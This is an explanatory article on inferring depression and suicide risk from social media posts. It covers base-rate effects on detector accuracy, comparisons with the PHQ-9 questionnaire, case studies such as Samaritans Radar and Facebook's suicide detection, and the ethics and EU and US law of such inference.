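Most of the people a detector flagged would not be depressed. Suppose a detector finds half of the people with depression and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In a balanced test, where half the people have depression, 83% of those it flags are depressed. In a population where 5% are depressed, only 21% of those it flags are. The figure for the PHQ-9 is little better, at 23%, but it finds far more of the people with depression.

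### From 300 people to 10,000

The 2015 CLPsych comparisons each had 150 diagnosed users and 150 controls. The example detector would flag 75 of the diagnosed users and 15 of the controls, so 75 of its 90 flags would be right. Now give it the posts of 10,000 people, 500 of whom are depressed. It flags 250 of those 500, along with 950 of the 9,500 who are not. The detector is exactly as good as before, but there are now 19 people without depression for every person with it, so wrong flags outnumber right ones. With π for the share of people affected, the positive predictive value is

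$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = 0.21$$

Coppersmith and colleagues warned in 2015 that each false alarm in their test could mean 7 to 15 in realistic use, which corresponds to 6% to 12.5% of the population being affected. The 15 false alarms in the test would then become 105 to 225, and the share of flags that were correct would fall to between 25% and 42%.

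Accuracy hides all this. The example detector gets 88% of the 10,000 people right, and a program that flagged nobody would get 95% right.

Flags for rarer outcomes are much less likely to be right. Suppose that 0.5% of people attempt suicide in a year, or 50 of the 10,000. The same detector would flag 25 of them and 995 others, so about one flag in 41 would be right. For half of the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than 0.25% of the people who make no attempt. No test with a few dozen people can measure a rate that low. The best six-month system in 2021 found 11 of 15 people who had attempted suicide and wrongly flagged one of 15 controls, so 92% of its flags were right. With the same error rates, only about 5% of its flags would be right in a population where 0.5% of people attempt suicide.

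### Facebook posts and medical records

The figures above are only as reliable as the sensitivity and specificity used to calculate them, and most published values for these come from studies with proxy labels. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used diagnoses from hospital files. Over 26 months, the researchers approached 11,224 patients in the emergency department of a large urban hospital. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their social media posts and medical records, and the researchers could retrieve Facebook data for 1,175. The records of 176 patients contained a diagnosis code for depression, and 114 of them had written at least 500 words before the code first appeared. The researchers matched each of the 114 with five control patients without a diagnosis, and used only posts written before the date of the depressed patient's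 first code. After one exclusion, 683 patients remained.

A logistic regression on words, phrases and topics had an AUC of 0.69. Posting times alone scored 0.54, demographic details 0.57, and the length and frequency of posts 0.59. For the 307 patients who had written something in every period studied, the six months just before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72. A window from nine to three months before gave 0.62, only slightly better than chance. The 0.72 is not clearly higher than the 0.69, because only 56 of the 307 patients were depressed, which makes its 95% confidence interval roughly 0.64 to 0.80. Later papers can make the 0.72 look more certain than it is. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites it with all 683 patients as the sample.

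This is among the better evidence in the field because the labels came from outside the posts and the patients had consented. It also has weaknesses that matter for screening. A code in a hospital file may record only that the patient mentioned a past depression. The researchers removed 40 possible controls who had related diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder, and another 36 who had been prescribed antidepressants. Real screening would include such people, and they are probably the hardest to classify. Of the 176 depressed patients, 49 had posted nothing before their first recorded diagnosis, so no detector could have identified them in advance from their posts.

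The topic most strongly linked to a later diagnosis contained the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues note that people with depression visit emergency departments more often. But people who are often in hospital also have more chances to have depression recorded, so the model may partly have learned who sees doctors. I-usage was linked to a later diagnosis nearly as strongly. That is surprising in a sample that was 70% Black, since Rai and colleagues later found no link between I-usage and depression among Black Facebook users. The difference may come from the labels, which were medical records in the first study and PHQ-9 scores in the second, or the link may come mostly from the other 30% of patients.

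### Other patients and volunteers

Later studies with consenting participants have had mixed results. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* linked the Facebook posts of 999 patients to their medical records. Language improved on demographic predictions for 18 of 21 disease groups, and did particularly well for diabetes, anxiety, depression and psychoses. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* used clinically confirmed diagnoses, and its models distinguished people with schizophrenia spectrum or mood disorders from healthy volunteers more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalisation. But the patients were already known to be ill, and distinguishing them from healthy volunteers is easier than finding them among people with ordinary troubles.

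Results are weaker in samples that don't start from patients. For *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (2022), Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues asked 1,006 Twitter users to fill in questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health. They trained a model to predict depression and tested it on the held-out 30% of users. Its predictions were weak and not specific to depression.

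A detector also has to improve on what a doctor already knows. When Liu and colleagues predicted PHQ-9 scores from Facebook posts, their best language model reached a correlation of 0.31 with the true scores. Predictions from age and gender alone reached 0.25. The typical error was 4.54 points with the posts and 4.63 without them.

### How a questionnaire compares

Eichstaedt and colleagues wrote that their Facebook model was about as accurate as screening surveys. The survey figures came from a different study, of 1,551 elderly Americans, whereas the patients in the Facebook study were 30 years old on average. Both studies also used medical records as the standard. Doctors often miss depression, so a survey that correctly detects an unrecorded case is counted as wrong.

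Diagnostic interviews are a better standard, and the PHQ-9 is much more accurate when judged against them. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 100 studies. In the 47 that used semi-structured interviews, the AUC was 0.90. The table applies the paper's figures to 10,000 people, 500 of them depressed. The row for the Facebook model is an estimate. It assumes that the scores of people with and without depression follow bell curves with equal spread, and that the threshold is set to flag 10% of people without depression.

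| Test | Depressed, flagged | Depressed, missed | Not depressed, flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector | 250 | 250 | 950 | 21% |
| Facebook model (AUC 0.69) | 140 | 360 | 950 | 13% |
| PHQ-9, score of 8 or more | 460 | 40 | 2,470 | 16% |
| PHQ-9, score of 10 or more | 425 | 75 | 1,425 | 23% |
| PHQ-9, score of 12 or more | 375 | 125 | 950 | 28% |
| PHQ-9, score of 15 or more | 260 | 240 | 380 | 41% |

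With the same number of false alarms, the questionnaire finds 375 depressed people and the Facebook model about 140. The Pennsylvania team's 2015 system had a different and probably easier task, which was to tell people who had announced a diagnosis from people who mostly hadn't. On that task, it found roughly 75% of depressed users at a false alarm rate of 10%, about the same rates as the questionnaire.

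The questionnaire's measured accuracy depends on which interview it is compared with and who is tested. Against fully structured interviews, its sensitivity at a cut-off of 10 was only 64%. Among people not already diagnosed or in treatment, the group worth screening, its specificity rose from 85% to 89%.

A detector could still be useful as a first step before a questionnaire. If the 1,200 people flagged by the example detector filled in the PHQ-9, about 213 of the 250 who are depressed would score 10 or more, and so would about 143 of the others. The share of correct flags would rise to 60%, and the other 8,800 people would not need to fill in the questionnaire. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is probably untrue because an unhappy person without depression may test positive on both. Eichstaedt and colleagues proposed using a detector this way, with a threshold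 that misses few people. But at an AUC of 0.69, a model that found 85% of depressed patients would also flag about 63% of the rest, so it would save little work.

### Where should the threshold be?

Researchers often report the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to use it. The choice of threshold should depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A wrong flag takes up a clinician's time and may cause worry, an unwarranted label or unnecessary treatment, though some people flagged wrongly will have anxiety or another problem and may be glad of the call. A miss leaves somebody without help, although nobody would have found them without the detector either.

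If *w* is the cost of a wrong flag and *m* the cost of a miss, it makes sense to flag anybody whose probability of being affected exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{w}{w + m}$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong flag, it is worth flagging anyone whose risk is above 1/11, or 9%. The example detector wrongly flags 3.8 people for each depressed person it finds, so it is worth using only if the benefit of finding that person outweighs the harm of 3.8 wrong flags. For suicide attempts, there are about 40 wrong flags for each correct one. Many people would accept 40 unnecessary phone calls to prevent a suicide attempt, but that reasoning holds only if calling the person at risk prevents the attempt.

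The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the people given a probability of 30%, about 30% are affected. Training on balanced data distorts these probabilities. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of depressed and control users gives Ana a probability of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. In a population where 5% are depressed, we have to divide those odds by 19, which gives her a probability of about 17%. Taking the 0.8 at face value would greatly overstate her risk, even if the model ranked people perfectly.

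Choosing a threshold on a small sample also exaggerates a test's accuracy. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people from pooled PHQ-9 data and picked the best cut-off in each. These cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and they overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With 1,000 people per sample the excess was 1.8 points, and it disappeared when the researchers fixed the cut-off in advance. Developers who tune a detector's threshold on the same people they test it on can expect the same kind of error.

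### Before the event and after it

Depression is easier to recognise in people who have just been diagnosed than to predict, because people may write about their treatment after a diagnosis. Before it, they write about poor sleep and cancelled plans, but so do many people who never become ill. The 2021 suicide-attempt task used posts from a set period before a known attempt, which a real forecast can't do because the attempt hasn't happened yet.

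Posts written before a diagnosis may still date from well after the illness began. Eichstaedt and colleagues note that doctors often record depression late, so their model may have picked up existing symptoms. Detecting those symptoms would still be useful for screening, but it wouldn't be a forecast.

Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit*, tried to separate the question of who will seek help from the question of how soon. They followed 6,337 people found in ten general forums, such as those on cooking and travel, and recorded when each person first posted in any of ten mental health forums. By June 2026, 12.1% had done so. They also studied 5,023 people from the mental health forums, all of whom had eventually posted there. The models used only earlier posts. The main score was the C-index, the probability that, of two people,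 the one who first posted in a mental health forum sooner has the higher predicted risk (0.5 is chance).

Words alone scored 0.763 at predicting who would seek help, and posting behaviour alone scored 0.797. Together they scored 0.823, and 0.856 on people who had joined the data later. Words scored 0.698 at predicting how soon people would seek help, while behaviour gave unstable results. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that behaviour shows who is heading for a mental health forum and that words show when.

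The behavioural scores are probably too high. Two of the features were a person's number of posts and their posts per week. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of weeks the researchers observed that person, which is close to what the model has to predict. A more flexible model on the behavioural features reached 0.941, and it relied mostly on these two. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to complex interactions between features, but the leaked observation time is a simpler explanation. The behavioural features were also poor at predicting which individuals would post in a mental health forum. Their average precision was 0.162, compared with about 0.121 for a random order and 0.244 for words.

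Both models that the researchers checked also overestimated the chance of an event. At a threshold of 50%, the combined model predicted almost no events within a year. At 6%, the actual one-year rate, it caught most events but raised many false alarms. The event itself is a proxy, because asking a question in the ADHD forum counted as seeking help but visiting a doctor did not.

### Does flagging people make them healthier?

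Correctly flagging someone helps only if it leads to something good. The studies by Eichstaedt, Kelley and Ahmed and their respective colleagues tested predictions without contacting the people their models flagged. The evaluation of ReachOut's triage system measured how fast moderators replied, but not whether members felt better.

The closest thing to real use is an early study that used no software, described in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024). In 2009 and 2010, researchers looked for first-year students whose Facebook updates mentioned symptoms of depression, then contacted them and screened those who were willing. These students were more than twice as likely to be at risk of depression. They were also reluctant to seek help in person, which is a problem for any scheme that ends with advice to see a doctor.

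Trials of questionnaire screening give some idea of what to expect. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (update)* found three randomised trials that isolated the effect of screening, in American heart patients, British patients with osteoarthritis, and Chinese mothers two months after giving birth. The trials showed little or no difference in symptoms, or their results were very uncertain. The task force recommends against routine screening with questionnaires, partly because false positives would take up appointments that other patients need.

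By contrast, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening all adults for depression in *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), with moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. It found too little evidence to judge screening for suicide risk. Both bodies were assessing questionnaires, which have far better evidence of accuracy than any detector.

The trials are not strong evidence that screening fails, either. In the heart trial, according to Negeri and colleagues, only 7% of participants reached the cut-off, so fewer than 40 people in each screened group could have been offered extra help. A trial of the example detector would have the same problem, because even among 10,000 volunteers it would find only 250 depressed people whose health could improve, and many of them might never start treatment. *Effectiveness of health checkup with depression screening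 on depression treatment and outcomes*, an observational study of middle-aged and older adults, found that only 10.8% of those who screened positive received treatment. At that rate, about 130 of the 1,200 people flagged by the example detector would be treated, and some of them would not be depressed. In the same study, screening was associated with fewer psychiatric hospitalisations but not with fewer suicides.

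### Trends, and patients who ask for monitoring

Researchers who have measured a detector's error rates can use them to correct an estimate of how common depression is in a population. If *f* is the share of people flagged, then

$$\pi = \frac{f - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} - (1 - \text{specificity})} = \frac{0.12 - 0.10}{0.50 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

The corrected estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the detector flags 11% of unaffected people, the same 12% implies that only 2.6% are depressed. Trends are also hard to interpret. A rise in depression from 5% to 6% would raise the share flagged only from 12.0% to 12.4%. A small change in how healthy people write, for instance after a sad news story, could have the same effect. Error rates can also differ between groups. Owen and colleagues report that an index of depression built from tweets put women at 1.5 times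 men's rate, compared with 1.3 in surveys of formal diagnoses. They link the difference to women's greater emotional expressiveness.

Monitoring people who have already had depression avoids much of the base-rate problem. If 300 of 1,000 such patients relapsed, the example detector would flag 150 of them and 70 others, so 68% of its flags would be right. But as with single language markers, nearly all the published accuracy figures come from comparing different people, rather than the same person over time.

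A patient who has agreed to monitoring can also be asked about their symptoms. Nine questions every fortnight would probably be more accurate than the posts, so a detector would have to add something between questionnaires or for people who stop answering them. Some developers are moving to text that people write for a health service. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) estimates severity from conversations with a mental-health AI. However, it also cites evidence that many models trained on a well-known set of recorded interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions rather than from the participants' answers. Eichstaedt and colleagues raise a different problem with posts, which is that people may change what they write if they know a program is reading it.

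## Is it acceptable to infer mental health from posts without asking?

Researchers commonly study public posts without asking the people who wrote them, and ethics committees often allow it. Objections become much stronger when somebody acts on the result, for instance by alerting a friend, sending the police or refusing an insurance claim. In the European Union, an inferred diagnosis is very probably health data, so producing one needs a specific legal justification. US federal law leaves most such inferences unregulated.

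### The case for going ahead

Supporters point first to the shortage of care. In *Natural Language Processing for Mental Health*, a report on a 2025 expert seminar, Atzil-Slonim, Gurevych and colleagues add that help often comes only after a problem has escalated. Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) see great potential for early detection and treatment, even though their paper, *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States*, is about the risks.

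Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze (2017) argue in *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* that too little research also leads to deaths, noting that more than 40,000 Americans die by suicide each year. They consider individual consent infeasible for collections that cover millions of people. Asking would also change who is in the data, because people who are withdrawn or ashamed are probably the least likely to consent.

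The posts are also public. If a friend sees from Ana's posts that she is awake at 4 a.m. again and starts to worry, nobody thinks the friend needed her permission. A program could detect the same signs for people whose friends aren't paying attention.

### Publishing a post is not asking for an assessment

Ana chose to tell her followers that she couldn't sleep. The inference that she is probably depressed is new information. She may not think she is depressed, and she can't correct or delete the inference because she doesn't know it exists. *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health*, an SCL article for technology lawyers, treats this "second-order processing" as a legal and ethical problem in its own right. Benton and colleagues advise researchers to protect such labels even when every post behind them is public. The worried friend's inference is different because the friend knows Ana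 and doesn't keep a file on everybody else.

In focus groups that Benton and colleagues cite, many Twitter users expected more privacy than the platform gives them and did not realise how long posts last, how widely they spread or what others can infer from them using software. Some people have a named account for everyday life and an anonymous one for a mental health forum. A researcher who links the two, even using only public data, could reveal a person's condition to people who know them.

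The label may also be wrong, and a wrong label can stigmatise someone as easily as a right one. In Relias Media's *For Researchers Using Social Media Data, Consent Is Ethical Worry*, the critic Kaplan warns that researchers may put people into inaccurate or stigmatising groups, and that other organisations may later use the data for purposes unrelated to health. Mistakes would also be more common for Black Americans, for whom models have performed much worse.

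Fears about how insurers, employers and police might use these detectors are partly speculative. But in 2009 CBC News reported the case of Nathalie Blanchard, a Quebec woman on long-term sick leave for depression, who said her insurer, Manulife, had stopped her benefits after seeing Facebook photos in which she looked happy. Manulife said it would not end a valid claim solely because of something on Facebook. People judged Blanchard's photos, but a detector could let an insurer make similar judgements about every customer, or an employer about every applicant, and people who were refused might never learn why.

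Supporters can reply that the harm comes from these uses, so lawmakers should restrict them and leave the research alone. That is harder when models are shared beyond the people who built them. Di Cara and colleagues, summarising the concerns of earlier reviews, note that someone could use a shared model to publicly infer things about people who had no connection with the original study.

### What users accept

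Users' views depend heavily on the details of the research. Golder, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Attitudes towards the ethics of research using social media*, reviewed 17 studies and found that people cared about the likely benefits, who the researchers were and whether the methods were valid. In a 2018 survey of Twitter users, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes found that few knew researchers could use their public tweets, and that most thought researchers should ask first. Their answers also varied with the subject of the study and who conducted it. Benton and colleagues cite focus groups on monitoring depression across a whole population, in which opinions ranged from enthusiasm to opposition.

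Consent rates in studies that did ask are also evidence. In the 2013 Twitter study, 40% of the people who filled in the questionnaires agreed to share their accounts. In the study that linked Facebook posts to hospital files, 26% of the patients approached agreed to share both. Some who didn't agree may have had no account or felt too ill to take part, and sharing medical records is a bigger request than sharing posts. Still, researchers who collect posts without asking can't assume that most of the writers would have agreed.

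### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people struggling to cope, launched a free app called Samaritans Radar. Twitter users who signed up received an email whenever the app found a worrying phrase in a tweet by someone they followed, with a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. In its launch release, Samaritans (2014) described this as a second chance to see tweets that friends might have missed.

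The charity did not notify the people whose tweets the app scanned or ask for their consent. Many Twitter users with mental health problems objected. According to Samaritans, they feared that bullies would use the alerts, and that people would censor their tweets and lose a place where they found support. More than 1,200 people signed a petition against the app (Civil Society, *Data from controversial Samaritans app to be deleted*). Samaritans at first argued that it was not legally responsible for the data, and that even if it were, protecting people's vital interests would probably exempt it. It suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised a week later. On 10 March 2015 it closed Radar permanently. Its chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, conceded that Radar "was not the right online tool" (quoted in Civil Society, *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app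 permanently*).

Radar is a difficult case for the view that anyone may analyse public posts without asking. Subscribers could already read every tweet the app flagged, and nobody else received the alerts. People still objected, because an alert marked a tweet as a sign of distress and sent it to subscribers whether or not they were the writer's friends. At the launch, Joe Ferns, the charity's director of policy, had argued that ignoring distress online risked driving such conversations underground, but critics thought Radar itself would do that.

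The scientific evidence was also weak. The launch release cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of at-risk tweets and suicide rates. An association between rates in populations doesn't show that a list of phrases can identify a person in danger.

A newer scheme gives the choice to the person being monitored. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May 2026, that lets adults nominate someone whom the company may notify if it detects a serious risk of self-harm. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the contact has to accept the invitation, that a trained reviewer assesses each case first, and that the message contains no transcript. Because the feature requires consent, users have to set it up themselves, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out that this may be difficult for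 someone already in crisis.

### Facebook's suicide detection

In November 2017 Facebook announced that it would extend its detection of suicidal posts beyond the United States. Rosen (2017) explained in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that the software looks for signs in the text of a post and in the replies, where comments such as "Are you ok?" can be strong indicators. It alerts Facebook's own reviewers, who decide whether to suggest sources of support or contact the emergency services. In the month before the announcement, the software's detections had led to more than 100 wellness checks, in which first responders visit a person to see whether they are safe. Facebook told the news site TechCrunch that users could not opt out.

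The numbers have grown since. Becker's Hospital Review's *Here's why Facebook's suicide screening tool is used in the US* quotes a 2018 post in which Mark Zuckerberg put the total at around 3,500 people in a year. In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), Facebook's parent company, Meta, reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in the previous year. Neither the 2017 announcement nor the 2026 one gives the share of false alarms or what happened to the people whom responders visited, so outsiders can't tell how often a visit helped and how often it only frightened somebody.

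Facebook left the EU out of its suicide prevention AI from the start. According to Fortune (2017), Rosen cited "sensitivities" and declined to discuss them. A legal expert interviewed for VICE News' *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe* pointed to Europe's stricter rules on health information. Becker's Hospital Review attributed the exclusion to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR can't be the full explanation, because it took effect only in May 2018, six months after the announcement. However, older European law already restricted the use of health data.

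The compromise that followed was odd because it let the software hide posts in the EU without sending help. According to Mosseri's (2020) *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, from November 2020 the software could make suicide-related posts in the EU less visible, and could delete a post when it was very confident that the post broke the rules. It could not pass the post to a human reviewer, who might have offered help. In the United States, the software had found more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services between August and October 2020. Daniel Reidenberg of the charity Save.org, whom Meta's *Suicide prevention* page quotes in support of the company's work, warns that removing someone's expression of pain can mean missing a chance to save their life.

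Britain, which had left the EU, allowed human review from April 2022 after Meta held talks with the country's health department and data protection regulator. At the time, Meta still hoped for a similar arrangement in the EU. It now says only that it can use the technology to get people help "in many countries".

Companies have also begun to estimate distress from what people type to chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% have conversations containing possible signs of psychosis or mania. NPR estimates from these data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that its system produces some false positives, and wrongly flagging one user in 2,000 would account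 for a third of the 0.15%. Since July 2026 Meta has alerted parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager's chats with its AI suggest a risk of self-harm. Staff review each case first, and the company prefers to alert the parent when a case is ambiguous. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help.

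### Ethics review

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve federally funded research on people, and many universities require its approval for all such research. Studies of public data can qualify for an exemption, but researchers still have to apply for it. Practice varies so much that two anonymous reviewers of Benton and colleagues' paper disagreed. One doubted that online data would qualify for an exemption if it included account names, and the other thought studying public posts was not research on human subjects at all.

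Members of British research ethics committees disagree too. Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick found that members with little experience of social media research tended either to insist on direct consent or to see public posts as "fair game", while more experienced members took a more nuanced view. Chancellor and her colleagues identify three areas of tension: this gap in oversight, the validity of the data and models, and the consequences for the people affected. Validity is partly an ethical matter because a study that can't detect what it is meant to detect exposes people to risk for little benefit.

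Benton and colleagues advise researchers to get consent where they can. Where they can't, researchers should publish a statement that describes the data and how it is protected, and let people opt out by supplying their account name. Researchers should store sensitive labels separately from the posts, linked by an anonymous code, and share data only with people who accept the same rules. An exemption from ethics review for public data doesn't cover contacting the users, which usually needs a full review.

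Opting out is a weak substitute for consent, since few people will see a notice on a research group's website. Withdrawing is no easier. The University of Bath's *Research using social media and other online data* notes that people may delete or change posts after researchers have copied them, and recommends that researchers consider whether they would find out.

### Hashed names and searchable text

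To hide users' identities in the 2015 CLPsych task, Coppersmith and colleagues replaced every username with the output of a salted hash, a function that turns a name into a seemingly random string. The "salt" is extra text added to the name first. As long as it stays secret, nobody can find matches by hashing a list of known usernames. The same name always became the same string, so @ana_kicks might appear as @q7Lx0b2Ef, and teams could still count how often people mentioned her. The organisers masked web addresses except for the site's name, removed location data, and reported removing information about users' devices. However, the documentation for the software Coppersmith, Mitchell and colleagues published for the task lists "source" among the fields it kept, and Twitter used that field for the app or device that sent a tweet.

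Most of the text was unchanged, so searching for a sentence could still lead to its author. The organisers also kept exact posting times and the date on which each account was created. The hashing protected against accidental recognition but not against someone determined to identify a user. For stronger protection, each participant signed a privacy agreement, secured their copy of the data and obtained approval from an ethics board. Compliance is hard to check once participants have the data, which is one reason the 2021 organisers used a closed computer system.

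The same problem affects published papers. Benton and colleagues recommend removing names and profile pictures, and either paraphrasing sensitive posts or using examples that readers know are invented. Paraphrasing stops people from finding a post by searching for its exact words, but it probably protects people less now than it did in 2017, because embedding-based search tools can find a sentence with the same meaning. Invented examples avoid the problem, but readers can't use them to judge whether the researchers labelled the real posts sensibly.

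Using donated data comes closest to ordinary consent. OurDataHelps, the project that supplied the tweets for the 2021 task, tells donors how it will use and protect their data. But donors are unrepresentative and few, as that task's tiny test sets showed, and their conversations may include messages from people who did not consent.

Newer guidance relies more on researchers' judgement than on fixed rules. LSE's *Using data from the internet and social media in research* (2026) notes that many people still assume research on texts raises no ethical concerns, and offers a framework for thinking through each case. The Scholarly Kitchen (2023) describes Data Hazards, a project that attaches warning labels to the risks of data research. Its contributors recommend talking to people with different experiences, because researchers may not notice risks they would never face. After Radar, Samaritans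 also accepted that it should have consulted more widely.

### European law

The GDPR forbids organisations from processing data about a person's health, including mental health, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", emergencies when the person is unable to consent, and scientific research that EU or national law permits with safeguards. European researchers therefore don't always have to ask. They may not have to inform each person either, if that would take disproportionate effort.

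The EU's Court of Justice has extended this protection to inferred information. In August 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that required authorities to publish declarations of interests online, including the name of a person's partner. It held that the name was sensitive data because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. In October 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the customer may have been buying for someone else. The court has not ruled on a depression detector, but on this reasoning the label "probably depressed" would be health data even if it was wrong.

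The exception for public data is narrow. Under the 2023 judgment, people make data manifestly public only if they explicitly choose, knowing the facts, to open it to an unlimited number of people. In October 2024, the court held that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not entitle Meta to use other data about it for personalised advertising. A public tweet that states a diagnosis may fall within the exception, but Ana's post about not sleeping does not make a diagnosis public. The emergency exception also fits Facebook's scanning poorly, because most of the people whose posts the software scans are neither in danger nor unable to consent.

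Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes analysing how someone types but not the content of what they write. Analysis of typing is a real possibility, since typing patterns are a possible early sign of movement problems, as SCL describes. An employer that ran a depression detector over the content of its staff's messages would therefore fall outside this ban but would still be subject to the GDPR. The Act also classes many systems for recruitment, for monitoring workers and for pricing life and health insurance as high-risk, which means extra duties for the companies that make and use them.

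### The gaps in US law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health-care providers, health insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't cover a social media company's guesses about its users. Federal ethics review rules apply to federally funded research, so they don't cover most of what companies do with their own data. Federal law lets a platform disclose the contents of messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

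The Federal Trade Commission can act when a company breaks its own privacy promises. In 2023 it made the online therapy service BetterHelp pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' data with advertisers, but this remedy applies only if the company made a promise. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to reject people because of a disability, including one the employer wrongly believes they have, but applicants would first have to find out that the employer had used a detector. Life insurers have more freedom because they may generally consider mental health when setting prices.

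Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that companies use algorithms to infer from data unrelated to health, and lets people sue over violations. It excludes information that a company reasonably believes someone has lawfully made available to the general public, so it may not protect people from a detector that reads only public posts.
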